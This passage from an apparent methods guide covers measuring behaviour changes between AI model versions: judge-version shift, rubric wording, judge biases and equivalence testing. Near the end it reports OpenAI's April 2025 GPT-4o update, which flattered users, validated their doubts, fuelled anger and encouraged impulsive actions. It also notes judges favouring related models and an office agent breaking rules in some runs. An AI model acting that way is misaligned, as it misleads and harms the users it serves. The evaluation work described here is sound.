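Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether judge updates are that simple. They collected 348 research proposals based on machine learning papers submitted to conferences, and had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score them. Of these, 48 were anchors, chosen to include 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The wider pool had 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. These are the shifts in the average score, in standard deviations,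 with 95% intervals. A positive number means that the new judge was stricter:

| Update | Anchors | Wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 (−0.49 to −0.15) | −0.33 (−0.43 to −0.24) |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 (0.01 to 0.61) | +0.11 (−0.03 to 0.26) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 (−0.96 to −0.34) | −0.45 (−0.62 to −0.29) |

A newer judge isn't reliably stricter. Qwen became more lenient on both the anchors and the wider pool. Gemma looked stricter on the anchors, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the interval for the wider pool includes zero. In two later tests on the anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's Pro model was more lenient than its Flash model by 0.42.

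The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, a more serious fault that its average doesn't show. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone who read a few would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, it also found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones.

The fault also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 pieces of code, the new version gave its most common score only 31% of the time. A judge that works well for one purpose therefore needs a separate check for another.

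Zhang and Yang also tested whether the gap between versions arose because the newer judges knew more. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal, and the gap barely changed. The test was weak, because the notes mentioned only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had found.

### Shifted origin, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an answer as

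$$s = g(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + b)$$

Here each $z$ is the judge's assessment on one criterion, each $w$ is the weight of that criterion, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ converts the total into the final score. An update can change $b$, the weights or $g$, and these changes have different effects. Suppose the old judge gives equal weight to stating a mistake and explaining it (all numbers invented):

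| Answer | States the mistake | Explains it | Old judge | Shifted origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |

*Recalibration* means finding a rule that converts old scores into new ones. If the new judge scores everything 0.5 lower, subtracting 0.5 from the old scores is enough. If the new judge gives three-quarters of the weight to stating the mistake, no rule can work, because X and Y both scored 6 before but now score 7 and 5. If the judge has lost resolution and gives everything a 7, converting every old score to 7 matches the new scores perfectly, but they no longer distinguish a plain correction from an evasive one.

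Qwen's update mostly shifted the zero point of its scores. A conversion rule based on 40 to 80 proposals from the pool typically removed about three-quarters or more of the average gap. A rule based on 24 anchors made the gap slightly larger, so the proposals used for recalibration have to resemble the ones the rule will be applied to.

For Gemma, the direction of the shift depended on the proposal. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang argue that no rule that shifts and stretches the whole scale could represent this. But a stretch could, because it lowers low scores and raises high ones. Better evidence for a changed order comes from comparing each judge's ranking of the pool with its own ranking in a second run. The figures are Kendall correlations,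 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Judge | Old version, rerun | New version, rerun | Old against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

If only sampling noise separated the versions, the value in the last column should fall roughly between the other two. Gemma's is far below both, and Qwen's is only a little below. The old Mistral judge was so noisy that it could barely reproduce its own ranking.

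A changed order can be an improvement. Of the six judges, the new Gemma agreed most closely with human reviewers. The company might well want to adopt such a judge, but it would have to rescore A's answers rather than convert their old scores.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a check before a new judge scores anything important. Both judges score a few dozen anchors more than once, about 200 calls in all, and the tester applies these rules in order:

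| Failure | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | Over half the new scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new judge |
| Changed order | The old and new rankings agree less than either judge's reruns do | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Shifted origin | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Recalibrate |

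For the correction score, the anchors could be 12 plain corrections, 12 evasive ones and 24 ordinary answers. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that work properly, if the set included clearly good and clearly bad examples.

They settled the thresholds after seeing part of the data, so the rules' success on the first three updates is weak evidence. The GPT and DeepSeek pairs were fairer tests because the thresholds were fixed by then. The result in both cases was to recalibrate, but these tests used only the 0.30 and 10% thresholds and skipped the rule about order. The two GPT versions' rankings of the anchors had a correlation of 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for their own reruns, so the full procedure should have led to rescoring. The rule about order would also have flagged Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

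That rule may be too strict. If the judge hasn't changed, all three correlations have the same expected value, and the old-new correlation could be the lowest about a third of the time by chance. A permutation test that shuffles which judge gave which score to each anchor would be safer.

The audit's estimate of a shift's size can also be wrong. For the GPT pair, the gap was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on the wider pool. Rescoring all the answers avoids this problem, so the company should use the audit to choose a judge, then rescore both versions' answers whenever it still has them.

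### The wording of the rubric

Changing the judge's instructions, or *rubric*, can also change the scores, even when the two wordings seem equivalent. Suppose the rubric changes from "How plainly does the answer correct the mistake?" to "How clearly does the answer tell the user that they are wrong?" If B tends to give the right date without mentioning the user's error, it may score much lower under the second wording.

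*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) explains why scoring the same answers again can't show how much a judge's scores depend on the wording of its prompt. If a judge always gives the same score under one wording, repeated scoring shows perfect agreement, however much the scores would change under another. In generalizability theory, the wording is a facet, and its contribution to the variance in scores can't be measured unless the wording is varied.

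Zhu proposes having a judge score 210 answers under three paraphrases of the rubric, but has only simulated this design, without a real judge. In a simulation without sampling noise, the coefficient for a single wording averaged 0.87, whereas repeated scoring would have given 1. Estimates from three wordings were imprecise, with 90% of the simulated studies falling between 0.67 and 0.99.

The company should score the answers from versions A and B under several wordings of the judge's instructions and check whether the difference between A and B changes. Wording mattered little in Messing's safety study, but given the reworded Mistral prompt, the company should not assume that this always holds.

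### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a milder form of this in a study of 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a reliability above 0.95 when they repeated their judgements. Yet when they saw each pair in both orders, Qwen picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini did so 62% or 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without position bias.

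A judge's agreement with people can also look better than it is. If people find A's answer plainer in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks A agrees with them 80% of the time without reading the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of the comparisons in one benchmark, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of the gap between those two figures probably comes from ties, which they left out of the 85%. With ties excluded and the other two verdicts equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

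A judge may also miss the change it is meant to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and had seven judges assess whether the claims went beyond the evidence. The judges' verdicts stayed the same about 95% of the time when the edits didn't affect the correct verdict, but changed only 32% of the time when they did. The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim broader than edits that made it more certain.

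Those figures depend on how large a change in score counts as a new verdict. A lower threshold would catch more of the meaningful edits but also cause more false reactions. Still, the weakness in detecting changes in certainty is worrying for the correction score, because "That date is wrong" and "you may want to check that date" differ mainly in certainty. The company can test its judge by softening the corrections in some of A's answers and changing only the layout of others. The scores should fall for the first group and stay the same for the second.

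Comparing the judge's scores with human scores also shows whether it is too lenient or too strict. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points, using answers built so that the right verdicts were known. It marked 10.4% of the missing points as present but only 0.1% of the present points as missing. A similarly lenient judge might credit B with corrections it never made.

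### Judges that favour their relatives

Judges often favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so blind scoring offers little protection against it. The judges were probably responding to something in the text.

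The preference can extend to related models, but not for every judge. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges chose answers from related models 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often, respectively, than other judges did, while a Qwen judge chose them 2.8 points less often.

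Such comparisons with other judges are necessary because a high score for a related model doesn't prove that the judge is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. But other judges are an imperfect standard, since they may have their own preferences.

A and B usually belong to the same family, so a preference the judge has for both cancels out. But a judge that is closer to one of them can bias the comparison. If the company used A as the judge, for example, A's answers might gain an advantage over B's. A judge can also favour newer models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images, reports that LLaVA-1.5-13B tended to favour its successors. A judge from another developer is safer.

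### What several judges add

Using several judges shows whether a result depends on one of them. If three judges from different developers put the change from A to B at −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain it. If they put it at −1.2, 0 and 0, the average is the same but hard to interpret until someone reads the answers on which the judges disagree.

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error of $K$ judges is

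$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

Five judges would cut the standard error by 55% if their errors were independent, but by only 13% if the errors had a correlation of 0.7. When Yang and colleagues sampled verdicts repeatedly, they found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen judges. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors, so using judges from several companies doesn't guarantee independence.

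Adding more judges doesn't correct a mistake they all share, such as counting a polite hint as a plain correction, and their agreement makes the mistake harder to suspect. The company still needs the blind check by human readers to find it.

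## Deciding whether a difference matters or the versions are alike

Two versions count as alike on a trait if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely inside an equivalence margin that the tester set before seeing the data. A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that they are alike, because a test with too few prompts or system messages can miss even a large change.

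### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

With all 600 answers under one system message, the 95% interval for the company's general claim ran from a fall of 1.09 points to a rise of 0.29. That interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with a fall of a full point, so the company could not honestly announce that nothing had changed.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reviews a decade of debate about statistical testing and treats "there is an effect" and "any effect is too small to matter" as separate claims that need separate tests.

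Drug researchers faced this problem decades ago when they wanted to show that a generic drug reaches the blood in about the same amount as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined the standard method of the time. Researchers tested for a difference, and if they found none, they estimated whether the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. If it did, they declared the drugs equivalent.

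This sounds careful, but it can reward imprecise measurement. Schuirmann's example is a small study with a margin of 20 units:

| Measured difference | Standard error | Older method | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Equivalent | Not shown |
| 10 | 2 | Not shown | Equivalent |

With the smaller standard error, a difference of 10 is clearly above zero, so the older method rejects equivalence even though the data also show that the difference is well below 20. In the worst case, the older method also wrongly declared equivalence 6% of the time in small studies and 9.6% in larger ones, rather than the 5% that many users assumed. This rate approaches 20% as studies grow.

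### Two one-sided tests

The procedure that Schuirmann recommended starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and requires evidence against it. *Equivalence Tests*, a 2017 primer by Daniël Lakens, covers the same procedure. If $D$ is B's score minus A's, $m$ the margin and $SE$ the standard error, the two tests use

$$t_1 = \frac{D + m}{SE}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{m - D}{SE}$$

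The first value tests whether any fall is smaller than the margin, and the second tests whether any rise is. In a large sample, both values must reach 1.645, which gives each test a 5% risk of error. This is equivalent to requiring the 90% interval to lie between $-m$ and $m$. The total risk stays at 5% because the true difference can't be both below $-m$ and above $m$.

The company's better design used 60 prompts and ten system messages. It gave a fall of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.17, so the 90% interval runs from −0.68 to −0.12. With a margin of 0.5, $t_1$ is 0.59. The interval extends past −0.5 but includes much smaller falls, so the company can't tell whether the change is large enough to matter. With a margin of 0.75, $t_1$ is 2.06 and $t_2$ is 6.76, so the versions count as alike.

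They also differ detectably, because the 95% interval, from −0.73 to −0.07, excludes zero. The two tests can combine in four ways:

| 95% interval excludes zero | 90% interval inside the margin | What the company can report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B differs from A, but by too little to matter |
| Yes | No | B differs from A, perhaps by enough to matter |
| No | Yes | The versions are alike, and no difference was detectable |
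| No | No | The test was not precise enough to answer either question |

In the second row, the company can report a difference that matters only if the whole interval lies beyond the margin.

Versions can pass only if the test is precise enough. With a standard error of 0.17 and a margin of 0.5, two versions with exactly the same true score would pass about 80% of the time. The single-message design has a standard error of 0.35, which makes the 90% interval 1.15 points wide. Versions could never pass with that design, because the band between the margins is only 1 point wide. With a measured fall of 0.4, showing that the true fall is smaller than 0.5 would require a standard error of about 0.06. Based on the pilot's variances, the company would need at least 28 system messages for that, even with unlimited prompts and repetitions.

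The value 1.645 is also too small when there are few system messages, because the standard error is uncertain. A more cautious choice is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of messages minus one. For ten messages this is 1.83, which widens the 90% interval to between −0.71 and −0.09. The interval is still within the 0.75 margin, so the versions still count as alike. With five messages and twice as many repetitions, the standard error would be 0.20 and the multiplier 2.13. The interval would then run from −0.82 to 0.02, and the company could not claim either that the versions differ or that they are alike.

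### Where the margin comes from

Schuirmann notes that experts in medicine and drug action, not the statistician, set the margin. The company likewise needs its margin set by someone who knows how much a missed correction harms its users.

The most defensible margin is the smallest change that would alter a decision. In Patra and Jha's main example, a school district testing a reading app decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. The company could ask how far the score would have to fall before it kept A in service or rewrote its system message, and translate that fall into changes in the model's answers. For example, if a plain correction scores 10 and silence scores 0, a fall of 0.5 is equivalent to one plain correction in 20 being replaced by silence. That may be acceptable in a trivia game but not in an assistant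 that answers questions about medicine.

A second option is the smallest change that users notice. The company could instruct A to be slightly gentler, then gentler still, until readers who don't know which answers are which can distinguish the new ones from the originals. The result depends on how many answers each reader sees. A shift of 0.4 is hard to detect in one pair of answers, but someone who uses the assistant every day might notice it within a week. Users may also notice a change and like it even though it harms them.

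The company could instead set the margin at the gap between two earlier versions that everyone accepted as the same. That margin reflects real experience, but perhaps there were no complaints only because nobody checked for a difference. Small changes also add up. If each of five updates lowers the score by 0.4 and each passes at a margin of 0.75, the assistant ends up 2 points lower. The company should therefore compare every new version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one.

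The worst option is a multiple of the noise floor. Suppose the company sets the margin at three standard errors, and the measured fall is 0.4 in both of its designs:

| Standard error | Margin | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.51 | −0.68 to −0.12 | Not shown to be alike |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.98 to 0.18 | Alike |

Under this rule, B passes only if the standard error is above about 0.30, so the company could help B pass by measuring less precisely. Schuirmann found the same fault in the older method. The noise floor is useful for checking whether a test is precise enough to settle the question. If the test isn't, the company should collect more data and keep the margin unchanged.

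Fixing the margin in advance matters because anyone who has seen an interval that ends at −0.68 can find reasons for a margin of 0.7. When people disagree about the margin, a report can give the smallest one at which the versions would count as alike, here 0.68, and let readers apply their own. Zhang and Yang do this in their study of judge updates. Giving both judges the same facts narrowed the gap between them by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16), and they report that their test rules out effects of 0.143 or more.

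### An agent reported as preserved

In their office-agent study, Kang and colleagues set no equivalence margin. They report a change only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference is larger than the variation between reruns. They count any other result as preserved identity, so a study with only a handful of scenarios would find that almost every time.

The 0.7-point gap between GLM and DeepSeek had a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.5, so its 90% interval is roughly −1.4 to 3.0. The pair is therefore borderline for equivalence at a margin of 3 points and clearly fails at 2.

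Whether 3 points is a sensible margin depends on how common the behaviour is. With GLM, the agent broke the rules in about 6% of runs, so a rise of 3 points would mean 50% more violations. A company in a regulated field would probably want a smaller margin, but this study is too imprecise to use one.

### Eight models and a margin of five points

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) ran equivalence tests in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. They use "drift" to mean how far an answer departs from an expert's reference answer, not change over time, and they compared rival models instead of successive versions. Each of 47 people put 62 questions to ten models and rated the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the reference, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then converted the ratings to a deviation scale from 0% to 100%.

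Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%. The other eight models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs among those eight passed the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points.

The 5-point margin corresponds to 0.2 on the five-point rating scale. Aledhari and colleagues call it pre-specified, but they justify it by comparing it with the gap of 30 to 48 points between the two best models and the rest, which comes from the same data. On specialist knowledge, that gap was only 19 points. A large gap between two groups of models also does not show how small a difference within one group must be to be unimportant.

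The paper's table of scores for every question lets us check one of the widest gaps, between Llama and DeepSeek. The average question-by-question difference is 2.9 points, with a 90% interval from about 2.1 to 3.7. This interval is within the 5-point margin, so the two models count as alike, but it excludes zero, so they are not "statistically indistinguishable", as the paper describes the whole group. The paper's stated test does not account for both models having answered the same questions. It would give an interval from about 0.5 to 5.2, which extends just past the margin, so the reported pass is hard to reconcile with the stated method.

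The scale also makes it easier to show that models are alike. The eight models received average ratings of 1.8 or 1.9, close to the minimum of 1, which left them little room to differ at the lower end. If both A and B scored near 0 for plainness, the company would have the same problem.

### Changes that cancel in the average

Two models can be equivalent on average without being equivalent on every kind of request. In the table from Aledhari and colleagues, Llama and DeepSeek differ by only 0.2 points on reasoning questions but by 4.8 on conversational ones. The 90% interval for the ten conversational questions alone runs from about 1.7 to 7.8, past the 5-point margin that the models stay within overall.

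An average can hide changes that run in opposite directions. In the Gemma update that Zhang and Yang tested, the new version judged poor proposals more strictly and good ones more leniently. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving an average shift with a 90% interval from about −0.01 to 0.23 standard deviations. With an equivalence margin of 0.25 standard deviations, the two judges would count as alike, although replacing one with the other would change which proposals succeed.

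The invented versions have the same problem, because they are alike within the 0.75 margin only on average. Based on the pilot's variances, the true difference between A and B varies across prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the differences are normally distributed around −0.4, B scores more than 0.75 below A on about a third of prompts and more than 0.75 above A on about a tenth.

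The company should therefore decide in advance which groups of requests matter separately, such as questions about medicine, and give each group its own margin. Testing each group separately takes many more prompts. If 15 of the 60 prompts concern medicine, the standard error for that group is about 0.29, and the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.48 points. With a margin of 0.5, the versions would count as alike only if the measured difference were almost exactly zero.

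Small groups can also suggest patterns that aren't there. When Kang and colleagues added persona and memory files to DeepSeek, compliance rose by 5.1 points under urgency but fell by 1.8 when someone disputed the rule. Averaged over all four kinds of pressure, it rose by 1.2. Each interval was at least 9 points wide and included zero, so these results don't show whether the files had opposite effects under the two kinds of pressure.

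For rare but serious failures, the company can set a margin on a proportion, such as requiring that the share of answers scoring below 3 rise by less than 2 percentage points.

### Many traits at once

Suppose the company measures 12 traits and wants to claim that the versions are alike on all of them. Each trait's 90% interval must then lie inside that trait's margin. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because if any trait has changed by more than its margin, that trait's test will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time.

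When all 12 traits must pass, identical versions often fail. If each trait has an 80% chance of passing and the traits are independent, all 12 pass only about 7% of the time. Raising the chance that all 12 pass to 80%, with margins of 0.5, would take a standard error of about 0.125 for every trait. Identical versions fail less often when traits are correlated, as warmth and gentleness are.

A claim that some traits have changed does need a correction, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure described earlier for prompts. Without one, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 46% of the time if nothing had changed. The company also needs a correction if it picks out the traits that passed an equivalence test and lists them as unchanged.

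### Equivalence for distances

A persona distance has no direction, so it can exceed the margin in only one way, and the company needs only one test. The versions pass if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. A permutation test can't provide that upper end, because the shuffling assumes that the versions don't differ at all.

The company can calculate it from the variation between prompts. On a scale where the reference persona is at 1, B's persona distance was 0.25 after the answers were rewritten to remove differences in layout, which gives a squared distance of 0.0625. If the standard error of the squared distance across prompts is 0.03 (also invented), the upper limit is $0.0625 + 1.645 \times 0.03 \approx 0.112$, and its square root is about 0.33. The versions would pass at a margin of 0.4 but not at 0.3. The calculation ignores any uncertainty in the reference persona's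 own distance.

The company can calibrate the margin by weakening the reference persona's instruction step by step and finding the distance at which blind readers start to tell the answers apart. Without this check, two versions may pass as alike only because the measure is insensitive. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, people rated Claude and ChatGPT 33.5 points apart, but an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers put them only 1.2 points apart. With a margin of 5 points on the automatic measure, the two models would have counted as alike.

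### The GPT-4o update that testers found "slightly off"

A new version can match the old one on every measured trait and still differ in one that nobody measured. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

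OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and the release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

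More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people may well prefer an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training, and believes this helped cause the problem.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model sycophantic. Equivalence tests can also miss a combined effect if a company tests each change separately, so it has to test the version it plans to release. For example, three changes that each lower the correction score by 0.3 points could all pass with a margin of 0.5, but the combined version would score 0.9 points lower if the effects added up.

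After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. That is a sensible response to this failure, but the account doesn't include how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy about most updates, their unease alone would be a poor reason to stop one.

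The testers' unease is more useful as a reason to run another test. The company could ask them which answers bothered them, turn the complaint into a trait to measure, such as "agrees with a user who is wrong", and have other people rate new answers from both versions for that trait without knowing which version wrote them. This would take days, so the release schedule has to leave time for it.

Dates also matter in a comparison, as the weekend of the withdrawal shows. OpenAI changed the system message late on Sunday to reduce the harm, then began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Someone who compared Saturday's answers with Monday's could have been measuring the new system message, the restored weights or a mixture of the two.

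### What developers publish about a new version

Developers describe how they tested major models in documents called system cards. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it published system cards for big launches to report safety testing. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it reviewed general behaviour less formally.

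If that description is right, a reader of system cards in early 2025 would have learned little about changes in everyday character or about updates between major launches. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it concedes that its release notes contained too little about them. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

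A reader can't judge whether two versions are alike from their published scores alone. If a developer reported 6.2 for the old version and 5.8 for the new one and called them "comparable" (an invented case), the result could belong in any of the four rows of the earlier table. The reader would need to know the interval, the margin and when the developer chose that margin. The reader would also need to know whether the developer collected and scored the old version's answers again for the comparison or copied 6.2 from an earlier document.
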